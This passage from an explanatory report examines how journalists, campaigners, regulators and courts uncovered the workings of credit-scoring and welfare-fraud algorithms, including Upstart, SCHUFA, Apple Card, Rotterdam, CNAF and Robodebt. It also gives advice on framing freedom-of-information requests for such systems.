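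Upstart disputed the campaign group's findings. Five US senators then asked the company how it used education data. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), who worked for the campaign group, quote parts of Upstart's reply. The company said it "groups schools using their incoming standardized test score" and did not use the applicant's own test scores. Senator Warren's office presumed that Howard's lower average score explained the higher price. Upstart also said that nobody set the groups or cut-offs by hand, which would mean that an algorithm set them.

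Upstart said it didn't collect information on colleges' demographics. Welbeck and Kaufman used public data to work out where 53 historically Black colleges would fall in Upstart's groups, and only two were in the top half. At the time of the test, Howard had been the only one in the top half, so graduates of other historically Black colleges may have faced even higher prices than Howard graduates.

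### Three years of monitoring

In December 2020 Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model with inside access. Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by average test scores. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm takes no position on the 2020 test. It found no evidence that any single input served as a close substitute for race or sex, but its method could not rule out that combinations of inputs did.

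It did find that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. This disparity isn't automatically unlawful, but it obliges a lender to look for a fairer model that works as well. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

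The monitor also found some price gaps between groups, but they were too small to meet its threshold for further review. This doesn't contradict the 2020 test, because the campaign group changed only the college in one applicant's details, while Relman Colfax compared whole populations of applicants using a later version of the model.

The parties eventually disagreed about what "works as well" means. Suppose the current model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, give or take one point, and a fairer one scores 79.5. Relman Colfax, the monitor, would treat the two as comparable because the difference is within the margin of error. Upstart said this approach would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and the monitor accepts that a court might agree with Upstart. According to a joint statement published by Upstart, the company also proposed its own fairer model, but the monitor did not validate that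 model's benefits.

Even when investigators have full access, the model can change before they finish their analysis. Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax had finished its third round of analysis, so Relman Colfax could no longer recommend the specific alternative it had found.

### Three thousand donated credit files

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people. The EU's top court treated its score as an automated decision. SCHUFA scores real credit histories, so invented applicants are little use for testing it. In early 2018 two non-profit organisations, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, started OpenSCHUFA. They hoped to reconstruct the scoring formula, so they asked people to request their own files and donate copies.

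The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA but only about 3,000 donations. Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) explains why so many people dropped out. The files arrived on paper several weeks later, and people had to photograph and upload them. The organisers couldn't send reminders because they had not collected email addresses, to protect privacy. Journalists at Der Spiegel and Bavaria's public broadcaster extracted the text and analysed roughly 2,000 files, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

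They found that older people, women and people who rarely moved house tended to score better. SCHUFA had produced four versions of its score since 1997 and was still supplying old ones. In one case, a person's scores under versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10%. Two banks could therefore get different scores for the same customer on the same day, and the customer might wrongly suspect random variation or a hidden input.

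A statistical score can rate people as risky because of their age or frequent moves and still be right on average. So the poor scores given to some people with no negative entries don't establish the Open Knowledge Foundation's conclusion that the procedure was "broken". To check the scores' accuracy, the analysts would have needed to know who later failed to pay. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), in the German banking journal bank und markt, defended SCHUFA on similar grounds, pointing out that young men more often have unmanageable debts.

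In *MA Social bias in scoring*, a master's student, waackph, later fitted surrogate models to the donated data. Age had a strong effect in both the banking and the mail-order scores. The advantage for women was clearer in the older versions and had almost vanished by version 3.

### Why the formula stayed secret

The journal summed up the campaign's result as "the formula is not cracked" and stressed that the sample covered only 0.0042% of the people on file. That percentage matters little, since 3,000 random files would describe 68 million people almost as precisely as they would describe one million. But the sample was not random, and the organisers acknowledged that the donors came mainly from certain social circles.

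The number of criteria was a bigger obstacle. Blasek (2025) reports more than 250 for SCHUFA's six industry scores, which leaves about 12 donated files per criterion. That is far too few to separate the effects of criteria that tend to occur together.

The organisers had planned to recruit people from underrepresented groups, but data collection ended in May 2018, when the supply of useful files stopped. The GDPR, a law meant to give people more access to their data, began to apply that month, and SCHUFA responded by putting less in its free reports. The reports no longer listed a person's scores under several versions, for example.

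SCHUFA had no duty to publish the formula. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that it was a trade secret, and the company argued that disclosure would encourage fraud, as bank und markt (2018) reported.

### What outsiders can check now

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a much simpler score, which adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA describes it as the world's first completely transparent credit score. People and businesses now see the same number. Previously, people received a "basic score" that SCHUFA did not give to businesses, according to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry.

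Anyone can now add up her own points and compare the entries with her file. Volunteers could also pool their results. If two people had identical entries for all twelve criteria but different totals, the published list would be incomplete. Volunteers could test individual rules too. PwC Legal explains that credit enquiries made within 28 days now count as one, so a volunteer who asks two banks for offers a week apart should lose no more points than if she had asked only one.

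The published points don't show how SCHUFA chose them, although credit scores are normally statistical. The lender may also use other data or a different SCHUFA score. SCHUFA says in an undated notice, *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, that only about 25% of its business customers have switched, including eight of the 100 largest. The rest have until the end of 2028. A person could recalculate her new score correctly while her bank relied on an old one, so she should ask the bank which score it received.

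Consumer advice centres continued to receive complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes people whose rating fell at the changeover although their finances hadn't changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Some who asked for an explanation received only general information. These selected cases can't show how common the problem is, but they show that people can know how many points they lost without understanding why, for instance, a recently opened credit card should count against them.

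### Apple Card: a suspicion tested

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service couldn't explain the difference, and he blamed a sexist algorithm. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

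In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services says its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and used regression to analyse data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Regression can separate the effect of sex from that of other factors. Suppose men's credit limits average $8,000 and women's $6,000. If the gap disappears among men and women with the same income, debts and credit history, those factors account for it.

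The regulator found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or caused by a neutral policy with unequal effects. Goldman Sachs could also identify the factors behind its decision for each person who complained to the regulator.

The couples on Twitter had in effect run a paired test, but their pairs were badly matched. Spouses who share a bank account may have different credit histories, for example if only one of them is named on the mortgage. The entrepreneur was right that a statistical model helped set the limits, but the regulator did not find that the model treated women unlawfully.

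Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the report includes neither the data nor the regression results. The regulator also cautioned that lawful factors such as income and credit history can reflect the effects of past discrimination.

The regulator was more critical of Goldman Sachs's transparency. US law makes lenders explain a refusal, but not a low limit or a high interest rate, so many of the people who complained had no right to an explanation. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator thought that better explanations and a quicker review could have prevented much of the confusion. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period, and Apple's website now describes the kinds of data the bank uses.

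The investigation also covered an input that ordinary test applications would have missed. For some months, Goldman Sachs let certain applicants with little or no credit history share their history of Apple device purchases. It offered this option only to people it would otherwise have refused, and stopped because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Rules, models and people at Earnest

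In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) attributes part of the alleged harm to "AI models". The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office), describes a more mixed system. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing by settling.

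| Part of the process | Kind of system | What the state alleges |
|---|---|---|
| "Knockout rules" | Written rules | Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card |
| Score for refinancing | Hand-set scorecard, at least at first | Staff chose the inputs and weights, which until September 2017 included the average loan default rate at the applicant's college |
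| Score for new student loans | Model designed to copy earlier decisions | It reproduced, at least in part, the refinancing decisions |
| Underwriters | Human judgement | Until 2018, staff could override the score, with no written policy on when to do so |

The refinancing scorecard was originally a rule-based system, but it still counts as AI under the settlement, which defines an AI model as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated lending decisions. The score for new loans was probably closer to a learned model, though the state doesn't name the technique. If Earnest fitted it to past decisions, it could have learned to reproduce the staff's guesses about who would repay.

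Earnest's refusal letters would have misled anyone trying to work out how it made decisions. Employees chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out some of the education factors in the scores. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but the model sometimes failed to give a specific one. An employee then had to explain the refusal without knowing why the scoring model had rejected the application.

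An outside auditor might have detected this by comparing refusal letters with paired applications. If the college affected the results but the letters never mentioned education, some of the stated reasons were probably false.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using colleges' default rates and rankings. It must also keep an inventory of its models, including the algorithm and data used to train each one, and a separate inventory of its knockout rules. These records could show which criteria people wrote and which an algorithm learned, but Earnest doesn't have to publish them.

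### What each method could establish

| Case | Method | Established | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart | Paired applications | The college affected the price | How the model used it |
| OpenSCHUFA | Donated files | Scores varied with age and between versions | The formula |
| Apple Card | Regulator's access to applicant data | Comparable men and women had similar results | How the model worked, as far as the public could tell |
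| Earnest | State investigation | A detailed account of rules, scores and overrides, which Earnest disputes | How Earnest built the score for new loans |

These methods suit different questions. A few dozen invented applicants could not have shown whether Apple Card treated women fairly overall, and donated files would have come mostly from people who felt cheated. The New York regulator's regression would not have exposed the problem with Earnest's letters, because it compared decisions without examining the reasons for them.

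Paired testing was by far the cheapest method and required no one's permission. It could not show where Upstart's criteria came from, but the published price gap led senators to ask the company, which answered them.

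## How were hidden models found in public benefits?

Paired applications could expose Upstart because its model set the price of each loan. In public benefits, a model often has no effect on the award. Eligibility and payment amounts are set by statute, and an ordinary program applies those rules. A learned model then scores current recipients to help the agency choose whom to investigate. Two claimants with the same income and rent get the same payment, even if the agency asks only one of them for bank statements.

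The letter looks like part of the rules because claimants must by law report their circumstances. It could read the same if the agency had picked her at random or acted on a tip. Even someone who suspects that a model scored her can't infer much from one letter, since an agency that checks 1,000 of 30,000 people at random each year reaches one in 30. Most of the evidence about these models has come from documents that agencies released, often after long disputes.

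### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this kind from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Investigators checked only documents in some cases, but in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. According to WIRED, government-backed auditors found in 2021 that citizens had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

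Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, worked with WIRED to examine the system. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, gives the full account. The city's first reply to their freedom-of-information request contained the code used to train the model, a list of its inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. Over the following year they received descriptions of the inputs and finally the trained model, a file they could run on their own computers. The process took nearly two years.

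Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent a web page of charts showing how each input was distributed. The reporters found that the page's code contained the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. They took legal advice, restricted access to the file and decided to keep it until publication.

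The training code showed that Rotterdam's system was a learned model. The city and the consultancy Accenture had fitted it to the results of past investigations. It consisted of 500 boosted trees, each applying up to nine tests, and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on matters such as a person's appearance.

### What raised a claimant's score

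With the model and the records, the reporters could run more perturbation probes than any outsider could through a web form. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was listed as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if the score exceeded the cutoff for the top 10% of scores in the original records.

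| Change | How much more often the model flagged people |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times |
| Dutch language requirement not passed, instead of passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch, on all the language inputs | 2.2 times |
| Mother with money problems, instead of a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

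Age had the largest effect on the score. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with the youngest people scoring highest. The model learned this pattern partly from people under 27, but its training data included only 52 of them, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880.

The results for parents show why the reporters needed both the real records and the altered copies. In the real records, parents were about 1.7 times as common in the flagged group as in the full data. When the reporters listed everyone as a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the model flagged only 1.09 times the usual share. Most of the difference therefore came from things that tend to go with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

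Some altered records described unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results. Rotterdam also withheld the outcome of each past investigation, which left a bigger gap in the evidence. The reporters could show that the model flagged women more often than otherwise identical men, but they couldn't check whether it was wrong about women more often.

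The outcomes would have been hard to interpret anyway, because some investigations had begun with anonymous tips or with sweeps of one group, such as all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken some rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. A model trained on such data partly learns whom the city used to suspect.

The model also didn't work well. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than random selection. If "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

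Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it now considers the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, an academic chapter by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says the city discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the Lighthouse report. By the city's account, the model had already been suspended for two years, so the reporting can't have caused the suspension, though it may have ended any chance of the model's return.

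### France's family-benefits score

France's family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), never hid that it had a model. It had published a short notice and the data protection regulator's opinion. But the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) wrote to the agency that December to complain that these documents contained almost nothing about the model's variables or their weights, and to ask for both.

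The group obtained the code of older versions and published its analysis in November 2023. According to a parliamentary question on the Assemblée nationale's website, each characteristic had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program added these up and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. With the usual logistic formula, a total of −2 gives a score of 0.12, and adding the largest coefficient raises it to 0.25.

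The French system is a fitted scorecard. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the latest version, which local offices have used since January 2026. Statisticians fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 randomly chosen files that staff had checked in full. The model estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the sample. The agency then freezes the model for several years.

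The random sample avoids the worst flaw in Rotterdam's data, because nobody had picked its households as suspicious. CNAF also excluded sex, nationality, address and records of how people use its website. One of the two formulas in the new version has 17 variables. For example, a household's risk rises if it receives the minimum income benefit or has a child over 19, and falls if its income is more than one and a half times the minimum wage.

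CNAF says the model triggered 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the total of 31.5 million. Most of those were automatic corrections based on data shared by other agencies. The model triggered between 6% and 7% of the checks done by staff, and 46% of in-person visits, the most intrusive kind.

Fifteen organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They want the court to ban the model. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the number of organisations had grown to 25 by January 2026. It also reports that the data covers 32 million people and that the model produces 13 million scores a month. France's official rights defender has also told the court that the model discriminates.

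The main legal dispute, which resembles the SCHUFA case, is whether the score counts as a decision. CNAF argues that it doesn't, since inspectors don't see it. Its opponents answer that inspectors receive the files ranked by score. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) quotes minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check the top 1% almost exhaustively. CNAF (2025) published the committee's warning of a "real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision if it proved decisive.

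In response to claims of discrimination, the agency says that its targeting affects poorer households more "by construction" and that random selection would only shift the checks onto other people. It has a point, because benefits that depend on income generate more errors about income, but this doesn't show that the pattern is lawful. An internal study compared claimants with the top 5% of scores to all claimants and found that people on several means-tested benefits were over-represented in the top group. The agency now disputes the reliability of the study, which its opponents quote, although its own statisticians did the study and covered every claimant in 2024.

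CNAF published the code of the new model on January 15, 2026. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended keeping that code secret. CNAF had not published the version it had used since 2019, and La Quadrature du Net asked for it on January 28. The coalition expected a hearing in the spring, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

### Sweden's checks on parents

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a learned model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. Parents can claim this benefit when they stay at home with a sick child. The agency refused to give details of the model to Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet because it said the details would help people evade checks.

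The reporters went to another public body, the Inspectorate for Social Security, which had examined the model for a 2018 report and still held data from that study. The report concluded that the model's design did not ensure equal treatment. The data covered about 6,000 people whose claims the agency had checked in 2017. The agency had picked roughly 1,000 of them at random and the rest by score.

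This data showed whether each check had found an error, which Rotterdam had withheld. The reporters could use the random group to see how common errors were among women and men, for example, and compare this with how often the model picked each. In November 2024 they reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, including many who had done nothing wrong.

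The agency said the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit received it whether or not the model flagged them. That doesn't answer the complaint about unequal scrutiny, and a check can delay a payment. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, while Sweden's data protection authority was inspecting it. The reporters never obtained the model, so its inputs and weights remain largely unknown.

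### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A learned model did only part of the damage in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which people often describe as the work of an algorithm. The tax authority used the model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. The model did not set the size of any repayment. Officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove a small part of their own contribution, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. It would have ruined families over small mistakes even with a perfectly fair model or random checks. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, and they refused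 payment plans to parents they had labelled as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Braun and colleagues note that the extent of the model's role remains unclear.

### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is probably the best-known algorithm in public benefits, but it did not use a learned model. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as her income for each fortnight. If this was more than she had reported, a program calculated a debt, and she had to prove it wrong.

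Suppose a student's benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300. She earns A$26,000 by working for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight. In the other 13 fortnights she has no income and correctly receives the full A$500. The program spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she should have received only A$150 each time. It bills her 13 × A$350, or A$4,550, although she owes nothing. That debt would have been correct if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

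Once people knew about the averaging, anyone with a debt notice and old payslips could redo the calculation and find the flaw without seeing the code. Ministers at first defended the letters as requests to explain a discrepancy. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

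### Arkansas's home-care formula

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to allocate carers' hours to disabled people living at home. That year the state introduced a system in which a nurse recorded a long list of answers about the person's condition, and software used about 60 of them to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could tell her only that the computer had decided.

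Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, which let its lawyers question officials and the formula's designer under oath. They learned that a software supplier had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes, and that the program did not handle cerebral palsy properly. The second error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. The state had not noticed either error. In 2018 a judge struck the system down because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change.

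The software applied fixed if-then conditions, and the errors that emerged in court were mistakes in writing them down. A tester working from outside might still well have taken it for a learned model, because changing two or three answers could move someone across a boundary and take away many hours of care, while most other changes had no effect. The rules also came partly from data, since researchers had used data on the care that people received to help develop the groups.

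### Spain's BOSCO program

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that electricity companies use to check which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. The law sets the criteria, and programmers wrote them into the software. Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, built an online tool to help people apply, and then heard from people who seemed to qualify but had been refused.

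In 2018, Civio asked the government for the BOSCO program's specification, test results and source code. It obtained the technical documents but not the code. By comparing the documents with the law, Civio found that BOSCO wrongly refused some eligible people, including some who received widows' pensions. A list of accepted pension types that left one out would cause this error every time.

The government argued that releasing the code would infringe its intellectual property and endanger security, and two courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered access. It held that intellectual property does not automatically bar disclosure when the state owns the program, and that the security risks did not justify complete secrecy. The judges gave particular weight to the program's role in determining people's access to a social right. Their reasoning did not involve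 machine learning, so the ruling should be just as useful to someone seeking the code of a learned model.

### Errors that hit everyone and errors that hit some

An incorrect written rule makes the same error for everyone in the same position. BOSCO's mistake could affect any applicant with certain kinds of pension, and Robodebt's could affect anyone with an uneven income. An investigator can therefore start with a handful of refusals and the text of the law. Rotterdam's model, by contrast, flagged some young mothers but not others, and its bias appeared only in flagging rates across thousands of records.

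Someone who mistakes a written rule for AI, or the reverse, is likely to ask the wrong questions. If a campaigner had asked the Australian government for Robodebt's training data, it could have truthfully replied that none existed, and she would have learned nothing about the division by 26. It would have been better to ask whether the calculation was lawful. In Rotterdam, a lawyer who asked only whether the city had applied the welfare statute correctly would have missed the model, because the statute governed the award of benefits and the city used the model to choose whom to investigate.

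Press reports can also blur this distinction. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that Rotterdam used its algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. That is roughly how many people the algorithm scored. The city investigated about 1,000 people a year, and only some of them lost money.

A written rule can be at least as harmful as a learned model. Robodebt, which used a written rule, raised unlawful debts against more than 14 times as many people as Rotterdam's model scored in any single year.

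### Freedom-of-information requests

La Quadrature du Net's letter is a good template for a freedom-of-information request because it lists specific items and describes a complete answer. Some of those items can also show whether a system is learned.

| Document | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| List of variables, with bands and cut-offs | Inputs that no letter or statute mentions |
| Coefficients with their standard errors | A fitted model |
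| Variables tried and then dropped | A fitted model, and whether sensitive traits were considered |
| Tender, contract and supplier's specification | The technique, the supplier and the purpose |
| Data protection and equality impact assessments | The role of staff, and risks the agency already knew about |
| Evaluations and test cases | Accuracy, or differences between program and law |
| Code and model file | The means to rerun the system |
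| Earlier versions | Changes, and a fallback if the current version is secret |

A standard error measures the uncertainty of a number fitted to data. An agency that replies with a table of coefficients and standard errors has therefore in effect confirmed that the system is a learned model, even if its covering letter calls it a set of criteria. Britain's published transparency records can help requesters find out which tools to ask about.

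Agencies most often refuse requests by citing fraud, privacy, commercial secrecy or security. On fraud, they argue that claimants who know the criteria will adapt to them. This argument is stronger for criteria such as spending patterns than for age or number of children, which people can't easily change, and it is weaker still for a version no longer in use. France released old versions first. Privacy objections apply to training data but seldom to a list of variables, and a requester can ask for totals by group instead of the training data. Even if an agency refuses everything, an auditor or inspectorate may hold the same records, as in Sweden. Contractors may also hold documents that the agency doesn't, so it helps to ask for whatever the contract obliges them to supply.

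Getting access also takes persistence and money. Lighthouse Reports (2023) counts more than 100 requests in a dozen countries, with appeals in almost all of them and rising fees in places such as Ireland. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it that level of access. In France, three years passed between the first letter and the publication of a current model, and in Spain, seven years passed between Civio's request and the Supreme Court's order. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had to sue for the WISeR records.

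Smaller systems can take less time to uncover. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a scorecard that Dutch municipalities used to rate welfare claimants for fraud. Requests over four months produced the scorecard and internal emails about its legality. They also showed that after the scorecard was withdrawn nationally in 2020, several municipalities kept using DPS-Matrix, a program that contained the same scoring spreadsheet. A request for "the fraud scorecard" or "artificial intelligence" could have missed this program. Asking for any software, spreadsheet or points table that helps staff choose whom to check is safer.
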